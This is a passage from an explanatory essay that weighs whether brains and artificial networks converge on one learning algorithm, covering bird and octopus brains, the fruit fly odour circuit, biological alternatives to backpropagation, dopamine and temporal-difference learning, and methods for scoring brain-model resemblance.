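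In the third paper, *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* (Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues, 2025), Stein Aerts's group trained neural networks to recognise the stretches of DNA that control which genes are active in each type of cell. They found that this control code was very similar in the inhibitory neurons of birds and mammals. The similarity varied among excitatory neurons, and was greatest between neurons in the bird mesopallium, which is part of the DVR, and those in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex.

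All this favours Puelles's view of the excitatory circuits, but the conclusion depends partly on how homology is defined. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues call two circuits homologous only if they also develop in equivalent ways, while other researchers count neurons with the same gene activity as homologous wherever they originate. Researchers also still disagree about how many regions the pallium has and how those regions correspond between species, according to *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints*.

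Another of Zaremba's results makes both kinds of evidence less reliable. In chickens, excitatory neurons from two distant parts of the embryonic pallium start out different and become strikingly similar late in development, so similarity between adult neurons doesn't prove common descent. But if one brain can make similar neurons in two regions, evolution may also have shifted a type of neuron from one region to another. Neurons that start in different places could therefore still descend from the same ancestral type.

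Some reported differences may also shrink as researchers look at more species. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues found no Cajal-Retzius cells in the chick pallium. These cells help to organise the layers of the mammalian cortex, and biologists had long considered them unique to mammals. But Columbia University's *Not So Different, You and I* (2026) reports that Eli Gumnit and others in Maria Tosches's laboratory found cells with the same core genetic regulators in species including chickens, salamanders and fish. According to UChicago Medicine's *Why birds are smarter than you think*, University of Chicago researchers also found that some neurons in birds and alligators share a molecular signature with neurons that connect different areas of the neocortex.

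Birds and mammals therefore seem to have inherited many of the same parts and then put at least some of the circuits together separately. García-Moreno's co-author Marco Grillo compares the circuits to the wings of birds and bats in Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025). We can count the three-station circuit as perhaps one and a half origins.

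### Similar wiring and densely packed neurons

Even if the circuits evolved separately, we need to know how similar they are. In *A cortex-like canonical circuit in the avian forebrain*, Stacho, Herold and colleagues (2020) used polarised light to map the direction of nerve fibres in pigeon brains, and injected tracers in pigeons and barn owls to see which neurons connect. In the mammalian cortex, some fibres run along the layers and others cross them at right angles, forming a grid of repeated columns. The team found a similar grid in the areas of the bird pallium that handle sight, hearing and touch. They thought birds and mammals had probably inherited the grid from a common ancestor, but the 2025 papers make that less likely.

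In the areas that combine information from several senses, the fibres formed an irregular patchwork rather than a grid. One of these areas, the caudolateral nidopallium, has many of the same functions as the prefrontal cortex in mammals, such as holding information in mind and choosing between actions. So birds seem to manage some of their most flexible behaviour without the layout that was supposed to explain it. This counts against the idea that intelligence needs a cortex-like grid, although a patchwork of fibres could still carry out the same learning algorithm.

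None of these studies measured how connections change with experience. Networks with different wiring can learn by the same procedure, as the comparison of language models showed, and networks with the same wiring can learn by different procedures. A wiring diagram is therefore better evidence about a brain's architecture than about its learning algorithm.

Neuron counts help explain how such small brains can do so much. In *Bird brains* (2016), Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues estimated the number of neurons in parrots and songbirds, a group that includes crows. They broke brain tissue down into an even suspension of cell nuclei and counted the nuclei in samples. The birds had about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of similar size, and a larger share of them were in the forebrain. A flying animal benefits from a light brain, which may explain why birds' neurons are smaller and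 more tightly packed.

The balance between brain regions also differs. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* uses the same data to show that parrots have 1.6 pallial neurons for each cerebellar neuron, compared with 0.98 in songbirds and 0.26 in mammals, so the parrot ratio is about six times the mammalian one. That is a large difference if the pallium and the cerebellum learn in different ways, as Byrnes thinks. But high neuron counts in clever birds don't help us choose between the unique-solution and giant-universe views, because more neurons should help a brain whichever algorithm it uses.

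### Octopuses and insects

The last common ancestor of octopuses and vertebrates lived more than 500 million years ago and had at most a simple brain. An octopus can learn to open jars and solve puzzles, so a match between its brain and ours would be stronger evidence than a match between the brains of two vertebrates.

The octopus's vertical lobe helps it store long-term memories and contains about half the neurons in its central brain. Bidel, Meirovitch and colleagues (2023) cut a tiny piece of this lobe into 892 sections and traced the connections with an electron microscope in *Connectomics of the Octopus vulgaris vertical lobe*. About 1.8 million fibres bring in signals, mostly about what the octopus sees. They spread out to more than 22 million small neurons, which converge on a much smaller number of output neurons.

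Other learning circuits have this shape. In *Cellular and synaptic organization of the Octopus vertical lobe*, Bidel, Meirovitch and colleagues (2025) list the mammalian cerebellum and the mushroom bodies, a pair of structures in the insect brain that store memories of smells. Like the vertical lobe, both spread their input over many neurons in a middle layer and then bring it together again.

The middle layers of these circuits don't all work the same way, and Bidel and colleagues call the octopus circuit unique. Neurons in the middle layer of a mushroom body or a cerebellum usually combine several inputs. In the octopus, each of the 22 million small neurons gets input from a single fibre, so the circuit makes about 12 copies of each signal. A separate group of about 400,000 larger neurons does combine many inputs, but it seems to inhibit the output rather than store memories.

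The octopus also has its own mechanism for strengthening connections between neurons. In mammals, intense use can strengthen a connection for a long time, and neuroscientists think this is one way brains store memories. *Cephalopod Behavior* reports a parallel process in octopuses and cuttlefish, whose neural networks evolved very differently from those of mammals. The octopus maintains the change with a chemical switch based on nitric oxide and doesn't need the NMDA receptor that many mammalian synapses use. This may be only a difference in implementation. If strengthening follows the same rule in octopuses and mammals, the chemistry doesn't matter to the algorithm, but nobody has established that the rule is the same.

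Some biologists think that these structures have a common origin. In 2010 a team led by Detlev Arendt found that similar combinations of genes are active in the developing mushroom bodies of a marine worm and the developing pallium of vertebrates. They argued that both structures descend from a sensory centre in an ancestor that lived more than 500 million years ago. The octopus's vertical lobe may share this origin, since *Cell type diversity in a developing octopus brain* reports that neurons there have similar gene activity to one kind of neuron in the fly's mushroom body.

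This is far from proof, because distantly related animals often reuse the same genes for different purposes. Even if Arendt is right, the ancestor's sensory centre might have been very simple, and the elaborate circuits might have evolved separately afterwards. But a common origin would make the resemblance between these circuits weaker evidence of convergence.

### How a fly tells smells apart

The fruit fly's odour circuit is one of the few brain circuits we can compare step by step with a known algorithm. Sanjoy Dasgupta, Charles Stevens and Saket Navlakha made this comparison in *Science* in 2017.

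A fly has about 50 kinds of smell receptor, so a smell reaches its brain as roughly 50 numbers. The fly first adjusts the numbers so that their average is about the same for strong and weak smells. It then passes them to about 2,000 neurons in the mushroom body, called Kenyon cells. Each Kenyon cell adds up about six of the 50 numbers, chosen more or less at random. An inhibitory neuron then silences all but the most active 5% of the cells. The roughly 100 cells that remain active are the fly's tag for that smell.

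Here is a small version with four receptors and six Kenyon cells. Each Kenyon cell adds the signals from a different pair of receptors, and we keep the two highest totals.

| Signals added | Odour A (9, 1, 4, 2) | Odour B (8, 1, 5, 2) | Odour C (1, 8, 2, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| First and third | **13** | **13** | 3 |
| First and fourth | **11** | **10** | 6 |
| Second and third | 5 | 6 | **10** |
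| Second and fourth | 3 | 3 | **13** |
| Third and fourth | 6 | 7 | 7 |

Odours A and B are similar and get the same tag, while odour C gets a completely different one. This makes learning easier because, if the fly gets a shock while smelling C, it can change the output connections of only the active cells, without changing its response to A and B. With 2,000 cells, two unrelated tags of 100 cells each would share only about five by chance.

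In the 1990s, computer scientists developed a family of methods called locality-sensitive hashing to search large collections quickly. These methods also use random combinations to give similar items similar tags. But the usual ones mix all the input numbers into a shorter list, while the fly mixes only a few at a time into a much longer list and then throws most of it away. When Dasgupta and colleagues tried the fly's version on collections of images and words, it generally found similar items more accurately than the standard method, especially with short tags.

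The fly's circuit does resemble an algorithm that engineers developed without copying the fly. But the two are more like different solutions to the same problem than one solution found twice, and the fly's worked better in these tests. The researchers could also have compared the circuit with any of hundreds of known algorithms, so it isn't very surprising that one was similar.

The tagging step also involves no learning in this model, because the connections into the Kenyon cells are fixed. The fly learns at the next step, where dopamine signals reward or punishment and changes the connections from the active cells. Each small neuron in the octopus circuit has only one input, so it can't combine inputs, as the fly's method requires. Two circuits that look alike in outline can therefore use different procedures.

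### How much the resemblances prove

Some of the most striking similarities between brains are very old. Neurons, synapses and most of the chemicals that carry signals between them are older than the split between vertebrates and insects, although some biologists think that comb jellies evolved neurons separately. Flies and mammals both use dopamine when they learn from reward, and they probably inherited at least the chemical, and perhaps some of its role in learning, from a common ancestor. Because the similarity is probably inherited at least in part, it is weak evidence that there is only one good way to learn.

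There are also many cases without convergence. Clams are molluscs, like octopuses, and have lived in the sea for about as long without evolving anything like a vertical lobe. Researchers study crows and octopuses because they are clever, so we can't use a list of clever animals to estimate how often evolution leads to intelligence. But clams are weak evidence about how many algorithms would work, since nothing suggests that they needed one. Differences between capable brains, such as the patchwork in the bird's association areas and the single inputs in the octopus, matter more for that question.

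Similar abilities don't rule out such differences. *Time in mind* describes tests in which the same cue leads to different outcomes depending on where an animal first encountered it, so the animal has to recall the original situation to choose correctly. Cuttlefish have this kind of memory but no hippocampus, the structure that mammals rely on for it. Cuttlefish and mammals match here at Marr's computational level, but they may use different procedures.

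Animals also share constraints that computers don't, such as having to grow their own brains. Coombs and Trestman (2025), in *Multi-trait convergent trends in the evolution of brains and cognition*, propose that vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods such as octopuses separately evolved complex brains, and that a few traits for guiding targeted movements by sight made this possible. Other researchers have challenged the proposal. If it is right, the resemblances between these animals' brains may partly reflect the demands of seeing and moving, which a language model in a data centre doesn't have to meet.

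Evolution also favours solutions that are easy to reach from existing bodies. Gumnit suggests that a cell type can duplicate, with one copy keeping its old function while the other takes on a new one. Adding many copies of a small neuron may be an easy way to enlarge a brain, which could help explain why wide middle layers are so common, whether or not they are the best design.

In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, Cannell counts both invertebrates and vertebrates among the lineages that converged on one learning architecture. Tosches, who wrote a commentary on the 2025 papers for *Science*, told Quanta Magazine that intelligence has no optimal design. But Tosches also said that vertebrates have only a few ways to build an intelligent brain, in contrast to the "wild west" among invertebrates.

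They disagree little about birds and mammals, then, and most about animals like the octopus. These animals matter more for forecasting AI because engineers don't have to start with a vertebrate brain, and the evidence on them fits Tosches's view better. The brains of distantly related animals share a few broad principles, such as storing memories by changing connections and spreading signals over many neurons, but we don't know that they share a learning algorithm. A likelihood ratio of two or three in favour of the unique-solution view seems generous to me.

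### The single origin of technological intelligence

Crows and octopuses are impressive problem solvers, but neither can do physics. If general intelligence means something close to the human range of abilities, evolution has produced it only once, as far as we know. Neanderthals made tools and used fire, but they inherited much of their intelligence from ancestors they shared with us, so they don't count as a second origin.

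A rare outcome can have many causes, so this doesn't necessarily mean that general intelligence is extremely hard to reach and requires one particular algorithm. Our ancestors also had hands, lived in groups, evolved language and could pass on what they learned. Even with a good learning algorithm, a dolphin would struggle to build a furnace, because it has no hands and lives underwater.

Cannell thinks the algorithm was not the obstacle to human-level intelligence, and describes the human brain as "just a linearly scaled up primate brain." If that is right, many animals already have roughly the right algorithm but lack the size, body or culture to get as far with it. The fact that human-level intelligence evolved only once would then be evidence about those other requirements, and would fit equally well with several algorithms being able to produce it.

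We would also see at least one technological species however unlikely one was to evolve, because otherwise nobody would be here to ask. In a 2012 paper on what evolution implies about the difficulty of AI, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that this problem matters less for abilities that evolved in other lineages, since we could have existed without clever crows or octopuses. These animals are better evidence than our own existence that evolution can readily produce fairly flexible learners, but they don't show how many algorithms could take such a learner to general intelligence.

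A second technological species might not have had time to appear either. Modern humans have existed for only about 300,000 years, less than a thousandth of the time since our ancestors split from those of birds, and we now control most of the places where a rival could evolve. With only one example of human-level intelligence, we have no independent pair to compare, so we can't make the convergence argument at that level.

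## Asking whether brains learn the way trained networks do

Artificial networks now do many things that only human brains could do a few years ago, so we can compare how the two learn. If the brain adjusts its synapses by something close to backpropagation, evolution and engineers reached nearly the same learning algorithm from different starting points. If the brain uses a substantially different procedure, there may be two practical routes to general intelligence, and findings about one may not apply to the other.

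### Whether the cortex has one learning rule

The comparison is simplest if the brain does most of its learning with one rule. In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle pointed out that the neocortex looks much the same everywhere, with similar layers and cell types in the areas for seeing, hearing and moving. He proposed that all these areas carry out the same basic operation, and that an area becomes visual only because it receives signals from the eyes.

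The most famous evidence for this comes from Sur's ferrets, whose auditory cortex developed orientation columns after it received signals from the eyes. In *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000) cut off the normal inputs to the auditory thalamus, the relay station for hearing, in newborn ferrets, and fibres from the eyes grew into it instead. When the ferrets were older, cells in the auditory cortex responded as selectively to lines at particular angles as cells in a normal visual cortex. But the map of columns was messier. It had only 1.1 pinwheel centres, the points where columns for different angles meet, per square millimetre, compared with 4.5 in a normal visual cortex.

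*Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) describes a follow-up study of how well the rewired ferrets could see. Destroying the normal visual pathway hardly affected their ability to detect lights, but destroying the rewired auditory cortex nearly eliminated it. The ferrets could also tell coarse stripes from fine ones, although their vision was less sharp than normal.

Makin and Krakauer don't think the auditory cortex acquired a new ability. The two areas already had similar circuits, so the auditory cortex may have applied its usual processing to a new kind of signal. This is a good objection to the idea that any piece of cortex can learn to do anything. But if Makin and Krakauer are right, two areas with different jobs process their inputs in similar ways, which is roughly what Mountcastle proposed.

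The result is harder to extend to the rest of the cortex. Marcus, Marblestone and Dean knew of no successful attempt to reroute vision to an area as different as the prefrontal cortex when they wrote *Frequently Asked Questions for: The Atoms of Neural Computation* (2014). They also list physical differences between areas. Some neurons in the prefrontal cortex have up to 23 times as many spines as similar neurons in the primary visual cortex. Spines are the tiny bumps where most excitatory synapses form. They suggest that the cortex contains many different computational building blocks. For example, sensory areas might specialise in recognising patterns, and the prefrontal cortex in linking a role such as "subject of the sentence" to a word such as "dog".

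Adam Marblestone separated two versions of the idea that the cortex is uniform in *A lightly-edited email conversation between Adam Marblestone and Holden Karnofsky* (2016). One is that all areas of the cortex share a common computation, so they process signals in the same way from moment to moment. The other is that they share a common learning rule, so they change with experience in the same way but can end up doing different things, just as backpropagation can train one part of a network to detect edges and another to recognise faces. Marblestone thought a common learning rule was more plausible, and guessed that the whole brain might use 20 or 30 basic processes.

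Most of the differences that Marcus and colleagues list are therefore compatible with a single learning rule. Differences in how synapses change would be more of a problem for that idea, and researchers have found some. In 2025 William Wright, Nathan Hedrick and Takaki Komiyama reported in *Science* that synapses on different branches of the same neuron in the mouse motor cortex follow different rules. Synapses on the upper branches tended to strengthen when they were active together with their neighbours, while those on the lower branches tended to do so when they were active as the whole neuron fired.

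These rules could still be parts of one larger procedure, since backpropagation also has several steps. But if the cortex has a single learning algorithm, that algorithm is more complicated than one rule that applies to every synapse.

### Why backpropagation is hard for neurons

A learner that makes a mistake has to work out which of its connections to change and in which direction, which is called the credit assignment problem. Backpropagation solves this problem, but there are two main reasons to doubt that neurons could literally carry out the algorithm.

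One difficulty is that backpropagation uses the strengths of later connections to work out how to change earlier ones. In the earlier example of a network with weights of 2 and 3, we found the right change to the first weight by multiplying by the second weight. A computer can look that number up, but there is no obvious way for a synapse to get information about the strength of the next one. Signals also travel along a nerve fibre in one direction, so error signals would have to return through other connections with matching strengths. The cortex has many backward connections, but nobody has shown that their strengths match those of the forward ones.

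The other reason is timing. An artificial network processes its input, then sends errors backwards in a separate phase. A brain receives new sights and sounds all the time, so error signals could get mixed up with sensory ones.

*Brains and backprop*, a LessWrong essay, summarises Geoffrey Hinton's replies to such objections. The objection about matching strengths bothered Hinton so much that for about a decade he gave up on the idea that the brain uses backpropagation. In 2016, Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed that networks can learn even if errors are sent back through fixed random weights. In our example, a backward weight of 0.5 would lower the first weight by 0.005 instead of 0.03, which is too little but in the right direction. A negative backward weight would push it the wrong way at first, but during training the forward weights tend to align with the backward ones.

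Random feedback worked well on small problems. In 2018 a team that included Lillicrap and Hinton found that it and several related methods did much worse than backpropagation at recognising a large, varied set of photographs. A year later, Mohamed Akrout and colleagues closed most of the gap by letting the backward weights learn too. So the backward weights don't have to match the forward weights exactly, but they probably can't stay random.

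The brain could also keep errors apart from sensory signals in several ways. *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* lists five from earlier models: weakening the backward connections, using different timing for the two kinds of signal, sending them to separate neurons, sending them to separate parts of the same neuron, and predicting the unwanted signals to cancel them.

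Brains might learn in much the same way as artificial networks even without backpropagation. A commenter on *Brains and backprop* pointed out that backpropagation is only an efficient way to calculate derivatives, and argued that the important question is whether the brain does gradient descent. If it does, but gets its derivatives in another way, we could still expect many findings about trained networks to apply to brains.

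### Changing activity before changing connections

In 2024, Yuhang Song and colleagues proposed a more distinct alternative, called prospective configuration, in *Nature Neuroscience*. In backpropagation, the network calculates its errors and changes its weights, which changes its activity the next time. In prospective configuration, the neurons first settle into the activity they should have had, and the weights then change to make that activity more likely in future.

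Song and colleagues illustrate this with a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day the bear has an injured ear and hears nothing, but the smell of salmon is as strong as ever. The bear should stop expecting the sound and keep expecting the smell.

Suppose that seeing the river activates one internal unit, which predicts both the sound and the smell, and that all three weights are 1. Backpropagation reduces both the weight from the unit to the sound and the weight from the river to the unit, because both contributed to the error. With a step size of 0.1, each falls to 0.9. The predicted sound drops to 0.81, but the predicted smell drops to 0.9 even though the bear was right about the smell.

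In a simple version of prospective configuration, the unit first settles at the average of what the river, the silence and the smell imply, which is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or two-thirds. This is too low to account for the smell, so the weight from the unit to the smell increases. If we choose a step size that again lowers the predicted sound to 0.81, the predicted smell is still about 0.97, so the bear has forgotten much less of what it knew.

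In simulations, Song and colleagues found that prospective configuration learned better than backpropagation under conditions that animals often face, such as seeing examples one at a time or living in a changing environment. It also fitted several sets of human and animal data. But on ordinary chips, the network's activity takes many rounds of calculation to settle for each example, and nobody has used the method to train anything like a leading language model. It might be a practical alternative to backpropagation on different hardware, though it might also count as closely related to backpropagation, because some versions make almost the same weight changes when the errors are small.

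### Looking for error signals in single neurons

*Frozen algorithms* explains credit assignment with the example of a tennis coach. If the coach only gives each serve a mark out of ten, the player will find it hard to tell what to change. Separate feedback on each aspect of the serve makes this much easier. Backpropagation gives every unit in a network its own feedback, and for a long time neuroscientists doubted that brains could produce feedback that precise.

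To check whether brains learn the way trained networks do, researchers need to know what each neuron should be doing. Valerio Francioni, a neuroscientist who worked at MIT, explained the problem to the McGovern Institute using the example of someone learning the piano. We could see which changes in the person's brain accompany better playing, but we wouldn't know which neurons to adjust to improve it further.

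In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by deciding themselves what the neurons should do. They chose two groups of four or five neurons in each of six mice. A striped pattern on a screen rotated according to the difference in activity between the groups, and a mouse got a reward when the pattern reached a target angle. More activity in one group therefore helped the mouse reach the target, while more activity in the other hindered it. The mice got better at the task over about two weeks.

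The team recorded activity near each neuron's cell body and in its apical dendrite, a long branch that reaches towards the surface of the cortex and receives many signals from other brain areas. They then worked out whether the dendrite was more or less active than expected from the activity near the cell body.

When the pattern was turning towards the target, dendrites were relatively active in the helpful neurons and relatively quiet in the unhelpful ones. This reversed when the pattern was turning away. All six mice showed the effect. A single signal for the whole brain should have affected both groups in the same way. Activating inhibitory neurons that quieten the apical dendrites removed the error signals and disrupted learning.

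These signals were faint. From the dendrites' extra activity, a computer could tell rewarded trials from unrewarded ones with 63% accuracy and predict success before the outcome with 57% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The signals also tracked whether the error was growing or shrinking, whereas standard backpropagation uses the error itself. Because the chosen neurons controlled the screen directly, the experiment didn't test whether the brain can pass errors back through many layers, which is what makes backpropagation so useful.

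Apical dendrites may also do something other than teaching. Xinhua's *Chinese team reveals how brain neurons support flexible decision-making* (2026) describes a study of mice that had to respond to sounds according to a hidden rule that changed without warning. The apical dendrites mainly reflected the rule a mouse had inferred, while the cell bodies mainly reflected the sound. Zheng Haowei (2026), in *为AI发展带来新启示，我国科学家破解大脑决策“微观密码”*, adds that quietening the dendrites weakened the cell bodies' signals for the mouse's choice.

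So quietening dendrites can disrupt a neuron's current activity. The mice in the earlier experiment might have failed to improve for this reason rather than because they lost a teaching signal. Francioni and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet distinguish between these explanations. Their result is good evidence that feedback in the cortex can differ from neuron to neuron, but several learning algorithms would produce feedback like that.

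The cerebellum may solve the problem differently. The Purkinje cells, which carry the output of its outer layer, each normally receive one climbing fibre, which many researchers think carries error signals. In *Cerebellar involvement in an evidence-accumulation decision-making task*, 82% of these cells were more active after mistakes than after rewards. The increase occurred whether the mouse had wrongly chosen left or right, so this signal was more like an overall score than advice about what to change.

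### Dopamine and the prediction of reward

The best match between a brain signal and a machine learning algorithm involves dopamine. In temporal-difference learning, the size of each correction to a prediction depends on the error

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now),

where r is the reward that has just arrived, V is the predicted future reward, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less.

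Suppose an animal sees a light, then hears a tone, then hears a click, and then gets juice worth 1. We can set γ to 1, start all the predictions at 0, and have the animal correct each prediction by half of the error. On the first trial, the only error comes when the juice arrives, and it is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. The prediction at the click therefore rises to 0.5. On the second trial, the click raises the animal's expectations from 0 to 0.5, so an error occurs there too. The table gives the error at each event.

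| Trial | Light | Tone | Click | Juice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| After many trials | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After many trials, juice withheld | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The error moves back to the earliest sign of the reward. The light keeps producing an error because the animal can't predict when it will appear.

Wolfram Schultz found that dopamine neurons in monkeys fired in a burst when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once a monkey had learned that a signal preceded the juice, the neurons fired at the signal instead, and they briefly stopped firing if the juice didn't come. Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague described how this pattern matched temporal-difference learning in *Science* in 1997.

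Later work showed a closer match. In 2022 Ryunosuke Amo and colleagues found that the dopamine response in mice can move gradually from the reward back to the signal, as it does in the table. In 2020 researchers at DeepMind and Harvard tested whether brains also use a recent improvement to temporal-difference learning, in which the algorithm predicts the whole range of possible rewards instead of only the average. They found that some dopamine neurons in mice behaved as if they expected large rewards and others as if they expected small ones, much as the improved algorithm requires.

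Huijeong Jeong and colleagues challenged the whole account in *Science* in 2022. They proposed that animals learn by looking back from an important event to find what might have caused it, and that dopamine marks the events whose causes are worth learning. In one test, they gave mice sugar water at random times. The dopamine response to these rewards grew, although temporal-difference learning predicts that it should stay about the same, or shrink a little as the mice come to expect rewards in that place.

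Lechen Qian and colleagues replied in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025. They taught mice that a smell predicted water, then gave some of them extra water between trials. If the extra water came without a signal, the mice's dopamine response to the smell fell. If a different smell came before the extra water, the response didn't fall. Jeong's model wrongly predicted a fall in both cases. Temporal-difference learning could explain both results, provided the model also learned how much reward to expect between trials. If unsignaled water raises that expected reward from 0 to 0.4, a smell worth 1 causes an error of 0.6 instead of 1.

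The dispute continues, partly because temporal-difference models don't specify how an animal divides its experience into situations, and a different choice can often make the theory fit results that seemed to contradict it. Jeong's colleagues later reported that mice whose rewards came ten times as far apart needed only about a tenth as many rewards to learn what predicted them. The standard formula doesn't predict this, although a version with an adjustable learning rate might.

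Even a perfect match between brain signals and temporal-difference errors would explain only part of how the brain learns. The error δ shows whether things went better or worse than expected, but not which of a billion connections to change. Similarly, DeepMind's discovered reinforcement learning rules set the targets but left gradient descent to adjust the weights. A brain could use temporal-difference errors and still solve this second problem, called credit assignment, in a completely different way.

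### How much data a child needs

Children seem to learn language from far less data than machines do. They hear roughly 2 to 7 million words a year, so a 13-year-old has heard fewer than 100 million. Meta trained Llama 3, a 2024 language model, on more than 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words. That is at least 110,000 times as many words as the 13-year-old has heard.

The brain may have a much better learning algorithm, but it may also have a better starting point. A language model normally starts with random weights, while a baby's brain starts with structure that evolved over hundreds of millions of years. A commenter on *Brains and backprop* mentions the "poverty of the stimulus" argument from linguistics, that children hear too little speech to work out grammar without some innate help. If so, a child could learn language faster than a machine even if both used the same learning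 rule.

But grammar may take less data to learn than this argument assumes. Since 2023, researchers in the BabyLM Challenge have competed to train language models on no more than 100 million words. The best early entries, which learned by backpropagation, scored fairly close to people on a test of English grammar. Much of the text used to train larger models covers things no child knows, such as case law, organic chemistry and dozens of programming languages.

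Children also learn from more than words. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10^14 bytes through the eyes, at least as much data as the text used to train a large language model. But this visual data can't be the main explanation for how children learn language, because children born blind learn to speak.

The fairest comparison would give an animal and a network the same experience. Lalit Pandey, Samantha Wood and Justin Wood came close in 2023 with newborn chicks. Chicks raised in bare chambers where they saw only one object could then recognise it from new angles. The researchers simulated what a chick would have seen in the chamber and trained transformers on the images. The transformers learned to do the same, so they didn't need more visual data than the chicks on this simple task.

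Machines can also make up for a lack of data with more computation. In 2021 a program called EfficientZero learned a set of Atari games from the equivalent of two hours' play on each. Its median score was slightly above that of human testers who had practised for about as long. It started with random weights and used gradient descent, but it also learned a model of each game and used that model to plan ahead.

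The gap in data is therefore weak evidence that brains have a different learning algorithm. Better evidence comes from the hippocampus. In 2017 Katie Bittner and colleagues showed in mice that one long burst of electrical activity in a neuron there could make it respond to a particular place from then on. The burst strengthened inputs that were active several seconds before or after it. Gradient descent usually takes many small steps, so this looks like a substantially different procedure, although it may store memories that slower learning in the cortex can use later.

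### What engineers borrowed from brains

Some similarities between brains and artificial networks exist because engineers copied them from brains. Sejnowski, in *Are brains and AI converging?*, writes that the layout of the visual cortex inspired convolutional networks, long the standard design for computer vision, and that research on how animals learn from rewards inspired temporal-difference learning. Hinton got the idea for dropout, which adds noise during training, by thinking about why neurons fire so irregularly.

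Temporal-difference learning is a partial exception, because its inventors drew on how animals behave and couldn't have copied the signal in dopamine neurons, which Schultz hadn't yet described. But an algorithm designed partly to explain animal learning was more likely to match the brain than one designed only to play draughts. Engineering also influences what neuroscientists look for in the brain. They look for temporal-difference errors and backpropagation because engineers have already developed them, and may miss learning rules that nobody has invented.

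Backpropagation has the strongest claim to having been developed independently of neuroscience, since people worked it out to steer aircraft and track rounding errors. If researchers found that the cortex uses it, or something close to it, that would be much stronger evidence for the unique-solution view than the match with dopamine. So far they have found feedback that differs between neurons. Backpropagation needs this kind of feedback, but so do several rival algorithms.

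## Comparing trained networks with cortex

Neuroscientists don't yet know which learning rule the cortex uses, but they can check whether brains and artificial networks end up with similar representations. They present the same pictures or sentences to both and compare the patterns of activity. Many of these comparisons have found a resemblance, and some researchers take this as a sign that AI and the brain are converging on the same solution.

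### How to score a resemblance

Suppose a monkey looks at 1,000 photographs while an electrode records how strongly one neuron in its visual cortex responds to each. We run the same photographs through a network and record the activity of its units. Using 900 of the photographs, we apply linear regression to find the weighted sum of the units' activity that best matches the neuron's responses, such as twice the activity of one unit minus half that of another. We then use this sum to predict the neuron's responses to the other 100 photographs. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real responses, which is 1 if they rise and fall exactly together and 0 if they are unrelated.

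We need the extra 100 photographs because a network can have thousands of units. If it has more units than we have photographs, some weighted sum of the units will nearly always fit the old responses perfectly, even if the units have nothing to do with the neuron.

A neuron also responds a little differently each time the monkey sees the same photograph. If its responses on two viewings have a correlation of 0.64, then 64% of the variation comes from the photographs and the rest is noise. Even a perfect model of the neuron would have a correlation of only √0.64 = 0.8 with the responses from a single viewing, a limit called the noise ceiling. If the network's predictions have a correlation of 0.6 with those responses, we divide by the ceiling to get a score of 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75.

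Dividing by the ceiling makes comparisons between noisy and clean recordings fairer, but it can also make a modest result look impressive. With a ceiling of 0.3, a network can get a perfect score when its predictions account for only 9% of the variation in the recordings.

Another method, which needs no regression, is to measure how different the brain's responses are for each pair of pictures, do the same for the network, and calculate the correlation between the two sets of distances. This method and regression can disagree completely. For example, a brain might have two neurons, one with an activity of 10 for animals and 0 for vehicles, and the other with an activity of 1 for large things and 0 for small ones. A network might make the same two distinctions with the strengths swapped, so that its animal unit reaches 1 and its size unit reaches 10.

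| Pair of pictures | Distance in the brain | Distance in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and elephant | 1 | 10 |
| Toy car and bus | 1 | 10 |
| Cat and toy car | 10 | 1 |
| Elephant and bus | 10 | 1 |
| Cat and bus | about 10 | about 10 |
| Elephant and toy car | about 10 | about 10 |

The distances correlate at about −0.5, so by this method the network looks nothing like the brain. But regression gives it a perfect score, because multiplying the animal unit by 10 and dividing the size unit by 10 reproduces both neurons exactly. The network contains the same information as the brain but scales it differently. Whether that counts as the same representation depends on what we want to know.

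The prediction method also affects scores on real recordings. In *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) tried several ways of predicting brain activity from the same networks. On one set of monkey recordings, the score was 0.80 with ordinary regression and 0.85 with a more flexible method that pooled data from different animals. On one set of human scalp recordings, the flexible method did slightly worse. Fitting the predictions to more brain data raised scores more than anything else they tried, so a low score may only mean that the experiment was small.

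### Networks that predict neurons

In 2014 Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues compared artificial networks with the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys, an area that helps them recognise objects. Networks that were better at recognising objects were also better at predicting the neurons' responses, and the best one explained about half of the variation in those responses that wasn't noise. According to *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025), a network that had learned only to classify objects matched the neurons better than one trained directly to predict their responses. This persuaded many neuroscientists that recognising objects was one of the main pressures shaping this part of the brain.

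In 2021, Martin Schrimpf, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues reported a similar pattern for language. They compared 43 language models with brain recordings from people who were reading or listening. Models that predicted the next word better generally matched these recordings better, and on some datasets the best models came close to the noise ceiling.

In *Alignment between Brains and AI*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) made a much larger comparison, with 594 vision networks and 36 language models. The brain data came from four people who looked at thousands of photographs in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood flow as an indirect sign of brain activity. The team divided the cortex into 180 regions and used a method related to the distance method. More capable models resembled the brain more, with a correlation of 0.89 for language models and 0.53 for vision networks.

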